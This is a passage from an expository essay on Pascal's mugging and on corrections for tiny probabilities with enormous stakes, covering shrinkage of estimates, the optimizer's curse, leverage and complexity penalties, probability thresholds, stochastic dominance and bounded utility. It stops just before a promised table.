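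Ord and colleagues instead calculated how unlikely disaster would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If, for illustration, an acceptable experiment may cause at most 1,000 expected deaths, then the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is, has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. In symbols, this product is P(not A) × P(X given not A). If the argument had one chance in ten thousand of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

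### The probability given a flaw

Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give P(X given not A), and the answer depends heavily on it. In the one-in-a-billion report example, a value of one in a thousand makes the probability of the catastrophe a thousand times the report's figure, while a value of one in a billion leaves that figure unchanged.

A flaw in an argument for safety usually just removes a reason for confidence, without being evidence of danger, so the reader should go back to roughly the probability she would have had if she had never seen the argument. Sometimes she has good grounds for that probability. For example, a woman who calculates that her lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning might have made a mistake, but she has also seen many people lose. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she made a mistake, and that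 her chance of winning would still be only one in a million if she had, then allowing for the mistake raises her probability of winning by less than 1 per cent.

A new kind of experiment has no such track record, so the reader is in much the same position as someone trying to estimate a likelihood under the catch-all hypothesis. Still, the formula doesn't restore the one-in-a-million floor for the mugger's story, because that story can have only a small share of the probability that the listener's picture of the world is wrong.

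The formula also doesn't forbid harmless acts. Ord and colleagues argue that, without a plausible mechanism, dropping a pencil and not dropping it seem equally likely to destroy the world. This cancellation argument failed when 3↑↑↑↑3 lives were at stake, but with 6.5 billion lives the probabilities don't have to cancel exactly. If one were 10⁻²⁰ and the other twice that, the difference would still be less than one ten-billionth of an expected death. The risk from colliders is harder to dismiss because physicists have described specific ways they could do harm.

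### Pulling an estimate towards the average

Large estimates of value present the opposite problem. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, criticises donors who multiply a series of guesses and give to whichever charity gets the highest result. These donors argued that a rough estimate was fine as long as it was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Going by the averages alone, people should choose the new one, but few would.

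The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

The general version needs a prior for the value of such options and a measure of the estimate's reliability. Let the prior be a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread. Let the estimate be e, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. Bayes' rule then gives

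adjusted value = (m/σ² + e/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

so the more reliable number gets more weight. If m is 0 and σ is 1, this simplifies to e / (1 + s²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, and with an error of 10 it shrinks to about 0.1.

For the mugging case, Karnofsky assumes that the error is as large as the estimate itself, so that the true value could easily be zero or twice what the mugger claims. The adjusted value is then

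e / (1 + e²)

which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Beyond 1, bigger promises are worth less. Someone who instead allowed a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim was worthless would feel very cautious, but she would still value it at 0.0001 × e. For a claim of a million, that is 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives one millionth.

The adjusted value falls only because he lets the error grow along with the claim. With the same prior, other assumptions about the error give quite different results:

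| Estimate e | Adjusted value if the error is always 10 | Adjusted value if the error is √e | Adjusted value if the error is e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |

If the error has a fixed size, however large, a mugger can still win by naming a bigger number. Wilder claims plausibly come with larger errors, but how well this protects against the mugger depends on how much larger the errors are.

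Karnofsky didn't want donors to calculate these adjustments routinely, because it is hard to say what the prior should be. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with everything people do for others. David Barry, commenting under the essay, showed how much this choice matters. He took a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100 and assumed that only the best 5 per cent of charities do so well. The typical charity then spends about $4,500 per life if nearly all such charities' costs lie within a factor of 10,000 of each other, but about $260 if they lie within a factor of 10.

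The practical advice in GiveWell's essay is to put more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support, which is consistent with the formula. If independent estimates all come to 10, each with an error of 10, the adjusted value rises from 0.1 with one estimate to 0.9 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Another reason to shrink estimates applies even if nobody makes extravagant claims. Suppose three investments are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimates of them have a standard error of 1 and are as likely to be too high as too low. If she chooses the investment with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 on average, so she should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one tends to be too high. With ten worthless investments the average disappointment is about 1.5, and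 with a hundred it is about 2.5.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. It is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If the three true values are 1 apart, the analyst picks the best investment 73 per cent of the time and her average disappointment is 0.54. If they are 3 apart, she picks the best 98 per cent of the time and her average disappointment is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation, but its general conclusion stood.

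Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) emphasises that the analyst's mistake is in her estimate of how much she will gain. Her choice may still be a good one. If all her estimates are equally reliable and she has the same prior for every option, shrinkage doesn't change their order. The order can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 3 shrinks to 0.5.

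Rough estimates are also the most likely to rank highest. If 99 worthless options have estimates with an error of 1, and one more worthless option has an estimate with an error of 100, the rough estimate will be the highest nearly half the time. When it is, it will average about 80. So a person who searches widely for the highest expected value will often choose the option she knows least about.

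Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them, an approach they describe as "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is right, this removes the disappointment on average. Karnofsky's essay recommends the same kind of adjustment, though Coverage Critic (2019) notes that it didn't mention the optimizer's curse directly.

### Thin tails and strong evidence

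Karnofsky's essay led to a long dispute, largely about charities that try to prevent human extinction. If humanity could have an enormous future, even a small reduction in the risk of losing it has an enormous expected value, which his formula would shrink to almost nothing. His critics objected that this result came from the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, so a value seven standard deviations above the mean should turn up less than once in several hundred billion cases. Yet vaccinating children in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones, and a normal prior based on typical charities could easily have ruled that out in advance.

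Karnofsky thought his argument would carry over to a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, but it does so only in part. High estimates shrink severely, but the adjusted value keeps growing with the claim. Suppose the typical charity has a value of 1, charities' values have a spread of one order of magnitude, and an estimate has an error of two. An estimate of 10,000 then shrinks to about 6, and an estimate of 100 million shrinks to about 40. These are medians, and the means, which expected value calculations use, are about eight times higher. Guy Srinivasan had raised the difference between medians and means in a comment on GiveWell's essay.

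The critics' point is easier to see with a prior that has a few very large values. Suppose that out of 1,000 charities, 500 do no good, 499 do 1 unit of good and one does 1,000 units. An evaluator reports a charity's true value 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise reports one of the two wrong values at random. She picks a charity at random and reports 1,000. She is probably wrong, because ordinary charities far outnumber the exceptional one, and the chance that she has found it is only 1.8 per cent. But even that small chance gives the charity an expected value of about 18. If a second, independent evaluator also reports 1,000, the expected value rises to about 245.

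If the exceptional charity instead does a million units of good, but only one charity in a million is exceptional, a single report still brings the expected value to about 18. Larger claims are worth less only if extreme values become rare faster than they become large. Karnofsky agreed that whether they do was the crucial question, and he thought that priors without this property had strange consequences, such as paying the mugger. Those consequences are a reason to want a prior with this property, but they don't show that extreme values actually become rare that quickly.

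The critics also argued that strong evidence can overcome a very low prior. The odds against running into a particular acquaintance in a foreign city may have been billions to one, but a good look at his face is enough to be sure it is him. In another of their examples, a magical coin always lands heads if the enormous stakes are real and is otherwise fair. Forty heads in a row would convince many people, although they multiply the odds by only about a trillion. A person with a prior of one in 10²² would need about 73 heads to reach even odds. The coin tests a prior better than the burning sky does because the example specifies how probable the heads are under each hypothesis, although in real life she would be quicker to suspect a two-headed coin.

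Karnofsky replied that he had never given any particular event such a low probability. His prior was about how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and ordinary good deeds also have remote effects. Suppose one action has a one-in-10¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, and another will probably save one life. The comparison looks like 10²⁰ lives against one. But if saving a life has even a one-in-10¹³ chance of leading indirectly to the same 10³⁰ lives, the first action is better only by a factor of 1,000. This is a good reason to distrust astronomical ratios, but it doesn't show that either action has a small expected value. The first action could still be much better, so the two sides disagreed less than the original formula suggested. Both thought that a charity needs a strong case for its likely impact, not just the claim that any chance at all would justify the cost.

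A reader can also shrink an estimate too much if the person who made it has already shrunk it. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the estimate has an error of 1, a raw estimate of 10 should become 5. If an analyst reports the 5 and a reader with the same prior mistakes it for a raw estimate, the reader will reduce it to 2.5, counting the prior twice.

### Corrections in opposite directions

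Toby Ord, lead author of *Probing the Improbable*, commented under GiveWell's essay that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for the mugging case and for the risks in his own paper. Karnofsky replied that the paper used a method he had just criticised. It allowed a 90 per cent chance that its own argument was wrong and still arrived at a risk estimate a hundred times the original. Karnofsky thought this allowance seemed cautious but was not, like the 99.99 per cent discount on the mugger's claim.

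The two corrections can give very different answers for the same decision. Suppose an experiment has one chance in a billion of killing 6.5 billion people, according to its safety report, so cancelling it would save 6.5 expected lives. Allowing for a flaw, with the values from the first example, raises this to about 6,500. Now treat this figure as a rough estimate with an error of the same size, and suppose that the value of a typical action is within about one life of zero. Shrinkage then divides the estimate by roughly 40 million, leaving about 0.00015 of a life.

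Both corrections combine an estimate with what the person would believe without it. The argument-error formula averages the two probabilities, so giving a weight of one in a thousand to a higher probability can multiply a tiny estimate by a thousand, but giving the same weight to a lower probability can reduce an estimate by at most 0.1%. Shrinkage can reduce an estimate by any factor, depending on how unreliable the estimate is.

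If the 6,500 already reflected everything the person knew about experiments, flaws and disasters, it would be her expected value, and shrinking it again would be a mistake. Shrinkage is appropriate only for estimates that leave out some of what she knows. The one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster given a flaw probably does, because Ord and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and nobody has a record of flawed safety reports to estimate it from.

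## Corrections aimed at extreme stakes

Shrinkage protects a listener from the mugger only if her uncertainty about a claim grows fast enough as the claim gets bigger, and nothing guarantees that it will. Several writers have therefore proposed corrections for cases with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. Some lower the probability of the claim, some change the rule for choosing between options, and some limit how much value any outcome can have.

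### Why a complexity penalty is not enough

Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's prior for every extra bit needed to describe it, and this penalty can offset stakes that are merely very large. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers a stranger's offer to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives in return for payment. A prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ corresponds to about 332 bits, and a complete description of the stranger's powers could easily take more. If it takes 400 bits, the listener can expect to save about 4 × 10⁻²¹ lives by paying.

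The stranger can then offer a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To offset this, the prior would have to be below one in a googolplex, which would require a description more than three googol bits long. The actual description is hardly longer than before, because a googolplex can be defined in a few words. Yudkowsky concludes that stakes need at least two exponentiations to outweigh the penalty. He thinks Bostrom's version of the puzzle, which offers 10¹⁸ days of happiness, doesn't raise the problem he had in mind, because he would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers.

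The problem can arise even when no one makes an offer. An agent calculates the expected value of an action by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the value it implies, then adding up the results. Suppose the nth hypothesis has probability 2⁻ⁿ. If it implies that the action saves n lives, the total is 2. If it implies that the action saves 3ⁿ lives, each term is 1.5 times the one before, and the total grows without limit. Ordinary predictions avoid this problem because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, but a hypothesis can imply any amount of value.

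De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the sum that defines expected utility fails to converge under quite general conditions. In his model, an agent sends a number to an unknown environment, gets a number back, and values the result according to a utility function. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits its observations so far. Each has a positive probability, no smaller than a floor that can be computed from the function's place in a numbered list of programs. Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function. Under these conditions, the expected utility of sending any number the agent hasn't yet tried is undefined.

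The proof compares how fast utilities can grow with how fast probabilities can shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program up to number n returns for the input in question. B is not computable, and it exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. De Blanc uses the program that returns B(n) to build a hypothesis that fits all the observations and has a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value. He follows a fixed recipe, so the floor makes the hypothesis's probability at least 1/q(n), where q is a computable function. Since B(n) exceeds q(n) for infinitely many n, infinitely many terms in the sum have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum can't converge. A computable utility function therefore gives well-defined expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

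Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. If utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. De Blanc writes that the agent could avoid this by valuing something other than its own perceptions, using a utility function that no program can compute, or leaving some computable environments out of its hypotheses. He suggests that the simplest solution may be to give the agent a bounded utility function.

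### A penalty for leverage

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different change to the prior in the discussion of Yudkowsky's original post. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide what happens to an enormous number of others. If a world contains N people and one of them decides the fate of all the rest, someone picked at random has one chance in N of being that person. A listener who has not yet looked at any evidence about who she is should therefore give herself a prior of at most 1/N. The stakes are N lives, so

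(1/N) × N = 1

and the offer is worth one expected life whatever number the stranger names. Yudkowsky allows for responsibility shared among a few people, which multiplies the limit by a constant but leaves it proportional to 1/N.

Evidence then raises the odds in the usual way. If it has a likelihood ratio of L, and L is much smaller than N, the probability rises to about L/N, and

(L/N) × N = L

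If the sky opens and the listener thinks this is a billion times more probable if the man is telling the truth than if he is not, his offer is worth about a billion lives. Because its value depends on the strength of his evidence, the offer is worth the same whether he has promised to save a googolplex people or 3↑↑↑3.

De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this prior, because the theorem requires probabilities to have a positive computable lower bound. Under this prior, a hypothesis that B(n) lives are at stake has a probability of at most 1/B(n), which shrinks too fast for any such bound to hold.

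On its own, the leverage penalty still makes the stranger's offer attractive, because five dollars is very little to pay for one expected life saved. A character in *Pascal's Muggle* negotiates a smaller deal, a five-hundredth of the lives for a penny, and the expected benefit is still one life. The penalty also fails to make the sum of expected lives across hypotheses converge, because a hypothesis with N lives at stake contributes one expected life, a hypothesis with N + 1 lives contributes another, and so on.

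Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. A hypothesis that takes K bits to describe and puts N lives at stake gets a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ/N, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of L makes the offer worth about L × 2⁻ᴷ lives. The total over all hypotheses should now be finite. The combined penalty also takes much more evidence to overcome. If the stranger's story takes 100 bits to describe and the burning sky favors it by a billion to one, or about 30 bits, his offer is still worth only about 10⁻²¹ lives. He would need another 70 bits of evidence to make it worth one life.

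### Physics that implies huge populations

A prior of one in a googolplex is too low for any experience to overcome. Yudkowsky generously caps the likelihood ratio of everything a person could perceive in a century at 10^(10²⁶), which is far smaller than a googolplex. In his story, the listener watches the sky split open and still refuses to believe that he can save so many people.

A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute brings him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. He works out that if they are true, future people could use dark energy to create about a googolplex lives. People alive now could prevent this by destroying themselves, so they would have enormous leverage over the future. The penalty assigns almost no probability to their having that much leverage, so he rejects the equations. He could accept them only if he became practically certain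 that humanity will never use dark energy in this way, although nothing in the equations supports that.

Yudkowsky replies that the universe we observe doesn't cause this trouble. Suppose the galaxies within reach contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms and could support something like 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. If their decisions are among about ten that settle the fate of all this life, the prior for being one of them is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. The eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Unless she is in a simulation or hallucinating, somebody who looks round a room has experiences that only early inhabitants of Earth would have, and these easily provide enough evidence. Branwen objects that the penalty would make people start out thinking that humanity has at most one chance in billions of affecting global warming, because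 so many future people would benefit. The same reply works there, since the evidence that we live in the twenty-first century is overwhelming.

The reply doesn't justify believing the equations for dark energy. The physicist could act as if they mattered, since strong evidence for them makes the future worth protecting whatever N is, but he would still have to say they are almost certainly false. Yudkowsky is uneasy about this split between belief and action. He also thinks someone who hands over five dollars after seeing the sky open should not claim the probability of doing any good is a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3.

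Mennen, who criticised the leverage penalty on LessWrong and returned to the subject in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, argues that people don't have leverage priors. Suppose the stranger provides overwhelming evidence for his claim about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then adds that if it is true, a certain outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. A listener with a leverage prior would ignore the tip because she would still be certain that the claim is false. Most people would at least consider a small bet at good odds. This shows that the penalty doesn't describe how people think, although it could still describe how they should.

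Mennen's other objection is about whether they should. In the example, there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of the listener, and a being will approach exactly one of them and kill the rest unless she pays. If this story is true, a rule of always paying would save nearly all of them. Someone choosing the rule for every copy in advance doesn't need to be the one approached, because the story guarantees that one copy will be. The factor of 1/N therefore disappears, leaving only the complexity penalty, which is too small to offset the stakes. This objection matters only to someone who judges rules in advance instead of single acts.

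The penalty also relies on a finite population. Branwen points out that if the universe contains infinitely many people, each of them could be in a position to affect N others. Comments on *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* add that an infinite universe might be the same everywhere, with no natural way to divide a total probability of 1 among its locations. In that case, it would make no sense to say that a random person has a 1/N chance of having leverage.

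### Ignoring very small probabilities

A listener could also keep her probabilities unchanged but refuse to act on the smallest ones. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended it in 2019, calls it Nicolausian discounting. If Bostrom's Pascal treated every probability below one in a million as zero, he would ignore his one chance in 10¹⁶ and keep his wallet.

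The result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Suppose a chemical plant has one chance in 200,000 of a gas leak this year that would kill 1,000 people. That is above the threshold, so the engineers should consider it. But if they list the leak separately for each of ten equally risky pipes, each entry has one chance in two million, and they should ignore all ten. Unpacking the leak this way leads the engineers to ignore the whole risk, whereas in psychology experiments, people's estimates of the total probability tend to go up when a description is unpacked.

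Beckstead and Thomas point out that an even chance of ten happy years can be ignored in the same way, because there are countless slightly different ways to spend those years, each extremely improbable. They suggest a better version, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes by value. It ignores an outcome, except to break ties, if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. The chance of a disaster as bad as the gas leak is one in 200,000 however many pipes the engineers list, so the leak now counts.

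Tail discounting doesn't settle how to divide up a series of decisions. Suppose crossing a road without looking adds one chance in two million of a serious injury. A pedestrian who discounts risks below one in a million can ignore this one at every crossing. But over 30,000 crossings the risk adds up to about 1.5 per cent, so she shouldn't ignore it when she decides on a lifelong habit. She needs a reason to apply the threshold to the single crossing or to the habit.

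People who ignore small chances are also easy to exploit. In Branwen's example, a man treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny on 1 to 19 and taking everything he owns on 20. The man therefore considers only the pennies he could win. If he plays 20 times, he has a 64 per cent chance of ruin.

That game is a bad bet, but he might get lucky. A money pump is worse, because it is a series of trades that each look good to the victim but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman ignores chances below one in a thousand and holds a ticket for a game with two stages. The game has one chance in a hundred of reaching the second stage, where her ticket has one chance in fifty of winning $10,000. Her overall chance is one in 5,000, so she considers the ticket worthless and pays ten cents to exchange it for one that is certain to pay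 $50 if the game reaches the second stage. If it does, her old ticket has one chance in fifty of winning, which she doesn't ignore, and an expected value of $200, so she pays a dollar to change back. She has then spent $1.10 to hold the ticket she started with. If the game ends before the second stage, she has lost ten cents.

She could avoid this trap by refusing the first exchange, since she can foresee that she would want to reverse it. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has examined such strategies in detail and concludes that money pumps still count against ignoring small probabilities.

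### When a gamble is better at every level

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) starts from the rule that we shouldn't choose stochastically dominated options, which is much less controversial than maximising expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates, even though it pays nothing on heads, because both tickets give an even chance of at least $1 and only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2. Tarsney proposes that a choice is rational as long as no other option dominates it.

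On its own this rule permits too much. It would allow someone to choose a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save at least one. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total amount of value in the world are very unsure how much there is apart from their own choice. This background uncertainty, as he calls it, can make one option dominate another that it otherwise wouldn't.

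Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take an even chance of saving three. If the background is spread widely enough, one extra life raises the chance of reaching any given total by only a little, and three extra lives raise it by almost three times as much. Half of that increase is still more than the certain life provides, so the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every total. This requires that very high and very low background totals not become improbable too quickly. The Laplace distribution, which falls exponentially on both sides of its peak, is suitable. The gamble dominates if the distribution's scale, the distance over which it falls by a factor of about 2.7, is at least 2.1 lives.

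A gamble with a tiny chance of success needs far more background uncertainty to dominate a sure thing. With a Laplace background of scale s lives, saving one life for certain reduces the chance of falling short of a low total by a fraction of about 1/s. A gamble that succeeds with probability p can reduce that chance by at most a fraction p, however large the prize. So the gamble can dominate only if s is at least about 1/p. If the chance of success is one in 10¹⁶, s must be at least about 10¹⁶ lives. With less background uncertainty than that, the listener may refuse even if the stranger promises to save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

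Tarsney's rule thus agrees with expected value in ordinary choices but permits people to refuse extreme gambles. How extreme a gamble must be before they may refuse it depends on their uncertainty about the background value. Someone who counts all the value in the universe might well be unsure of the total by more than 10¹⁶ lives, and the rule could then require her to accept the gamble.

### Limiting the value of outcomes

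A bounded utility function sets a limit that no outcome can exceed. One simple example counts N saved lives as

u(N) = C × N / (N + C)

where C is the limit. If C is a trillion, saving a thousand lives counts as almost exactly 1,000, saving a trillion counts as half a trillion, and no number counts as more than a trillion. A one-in-10¹⁶ chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 people is then worth 0.0001 of a life. The sums in de Blanc's theorem also converge, because no average can exceed the largest value in it.

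Some support for this approach doesn't depend on the mugger. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, in their full form, imply that utility is bounded. Mennen also offers a case without tiny probabilities. Either humanity is certain to grow into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people, or it has a 10 per cent chance of reaching 10¹⁰² and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of people, yet Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the certain civilisation. But people who choose it may care a great deal about whether humanity survives at all, as well as how many people there are.

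A bound must be low enough to protect the listener but high enough that she still cares about what matters. Branwen imagines an immortal agent that reaches its limit after about a million years and then sits still until it starves, because no action can improve anything. With the formula above, an agent never quite reaches the limit, but it comes close enough to behave oddly. If it were certain of saving 10¹⁵ lives, it would refuse to trade that for a 99.8 per cent chance of saving any larger number.

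A listener who wants protection from threats needs a lower limit too. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even harder to accept than an upper one, because further years of misery don't seem less bad when there has already been a lot of it.

They also argue that a bound makes choices depend on places that nobody can affect. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a distant galaxy contains 10¹⁶ happy people. One project has one chance in 10,000 of creating 10¹⁶ people here, and can succeed only if the galaxy is empty. Another has one chance in ten of creating 10¹⁹ people, and can succeed only if the galaxy is full. The second project creates a thousand times as many people with a thousand times the probability. But with a bound of a trillion, the distant people, if they exist, already account for almost all the available value, so the first project is worth about 100 million and the second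 about 10 million. It is hard to believe that whether people live in a galaxy we can never reach should reverse this choice.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no general way of comparing gambles avoids such drawbacks. In their example, a dying woman receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

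If she was right to make every exchange, and if a series of improvements always leads to something better, then the last ticket is better than the first. A theory with this implication is reckless, meaning that it ranks a tiny chance of a big enough prize above any certain good, however large. On a timid theory, at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. The only way to avoid both is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before it while the last is not better than the first.

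Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no limit and timid if it does. Complexity and leverage penalties change how much the woman believes the devil, but once she accepts his probabilities, they don't affect which exchanges she should make. Ordinary caution doesn't help either. Beckstead and Thomas consider a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets cautious people give less weight to improbable good outcomes. If it replaces a probability p with p², one chance in 10¹⁶ counts as one in 10³², and the mugger can make up for this by adding 16 zeros to his offer.

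They argue against timidity with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 the rest of the time. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change is an improvement, the final raffle must be better than the original. A timid theory has to deny that every change is an improvement. With the trillion limit above, the first change it rejects is the one that raises the larger number from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. It would give up a 9.9 per cent chance of saving ten times as many people to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of saving one person fewer.

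*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply on a philosophy blog, rejects the demand for a general theory. It argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history, and that it isn't irrational to set the theory aside when it leads to paradox. This is a reasonable reply to the devil at the 50,000th exchange, but it is less helpful at the tenth, when the theory still seems to work and the woman has to decide whether to go on.

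### The same corrections at ordinary stakes

A cap on value doesn't rule out the 20,000 livres that Bostrom's mugger offered before he mentioned magic. A probability threshold of one in a million doesn't help either, since Pascal gave that promise one chance in a thousand. The leverage penalty doesn't apply, because nobody else's fate is at stake, and a promise to return money is about as simple as a claim can be. Stochastic dominance may make matters worse, because handing over the wallet dominates keeping it if Pascal's uncertainty about his other wealth follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 13,000 livres or more. None of these corrections addresses the main problem, that the mugger tailored his offer to Pascal's answer.

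These corrections don't help the conservationist with her moth either. Her decision depends on whether the chance of serious harm is closer to 10 per cent or 25 per cent, and both figures are far above any threshold meant for dismissing muggers' claims. A complexity penalty could in principle distinguish them, but they differ by only 1.3 bits. Nobody can measure the length of a hypothesis's shortest description that precisely, partly because it depends on the programming language.

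Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is a harder test, because its mugger cites real research. He hands Pascal's descendant published work on the future of humanity, and this modern Pascal checks that it is genuine. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could still be born. The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and Pascal gives this one chance in a billion. The mugger adds that the only vaccine will come from a company that also brews the pub's beer, and that the company will lose its electricity unless somebody buys one more pint. Pascal gives that one chance in a million.

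Multiplying the two gives one chance in a quadrillion of saving ten quadrillion people, or ten expected lives for the price of a pint. Pascal objects that humanity is 99 per cent likely to die out some other way before the billion years are over, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. The mugger values this at 200 days, and Pascal buys the pint. The correct figure is 2,000 days, since the mugger assumes a lifetime of 20,000.

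The research supports only the ten quadrillion figure. It contains nothing about a plague, a vaccine or an unpaid electricity bill, and Pascal made up the probabilities for those on the spot. Checking the sources made the mugger seem more trustworthy but did not support the doubtful part of his story.

Pascal would not have bought the pint if he had ignored probabilities below one in a million, or if he had capped the value of any outcome at a trillion lives. With that cap, the pint is worth only 0.001 of a life, even before he allows for later extinction. But the cap also values ten quadrillion future people hardly more than a trillion. If he raises it enough to value them all almost fully, the pint is again worth about ten expected lives.

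The leverage penalty helps in a different way, by giving Pascal a useful check on his arithmetic. He knows that he is one of roughly ten billion people alive today, so the penalty for living this early in history is easy to overcome. That leaves a one in ten billion chance that, if anyone's pint matters, it is his. His estimate of one in a quadrillion therefore implies a one in 100,000 chance that some living person's pint will decide the fate of humanity, which is absurdly high. If he lowers this chance to one in a billion, which is also a guess, the pint is worth 0.001 of a life.

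The mugger then warns Pascal that everything he does has some effect on the risk of extinction. The route to one shop passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make a future leader more aggressive. As in the mugging case, it isn't enough for the two risks to roughly cancel. If the shops differ by only one chance in 10¹⁷ of causing extinction, the difference is worth a tenth of a life, which easily outweighs the price of groceries. Pascal could ignore this difference if he used a threshold or a low enough bound, but distrusting the mugger wouldn't help, because he could have thought of the envoy himself.

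## Weighing a claim from a source that may be lying

Bostrom's mugger offered Pascal 2,000 times the contents of his wallet because Pascal had just put the chance of repayment at one in a thousand. A man who meant to pay would have no particular reason to pick that figure. Pascal should therefore have treated the offer as evidence about the man by comparing how likely an honest person and a liar were to make it.

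### How often liars and honest people name the same number

Suppose a fraction q of the people who make a certain kind of claim are honest, meaning that what they claim is true. Let h(N) be the chance that an honest source names stakes of N, and l(N) the chance that a liar does. Of all the people who make such claims, a fraction q × h(N) tell the truth and name N, while a fraction (1 − q) × l(N) lie and name N. For a listener who has just heard N, the probability that the claim is true is therefore

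P(true given N) = q × h(N) / (q × h(N) + (1 − q) × l(N))

This is Bayes' rule with h(N)/l(N) as the likelihood ratio. The applications that follow are illustrations with invented figures, not results from the literature.

Suppose that one stranger in a thousand would really repay Pascal. Suppose also that an honest stranger has a one in 10,000 chance of offering 2,000 times the wallet's contents, while a liar who has just heard Pascal's odds has a one in ten chance. A liar is then a thousand times more likely than an honest stranger to make this offer, so the probability of repayment drops to about one in a million. At that probability, the promised 20,000 livres have an expected value of 0.02 livres, and Pascal should keep the 10 he has. His estimate of one in a thousand may have been good before he heard the offer, but he was wrong to keep using it afterwards.

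The same reasoning gives less protection in the mugging case. With q set to one in a billion, the table compares two assumptions about how liars choose their numbers. Under the first, liars and honest sources are equally likely to name any given N. Under the second, h(N)/l(N) equals 1,000/N, so the larger the number, the more likely it came from a liar.

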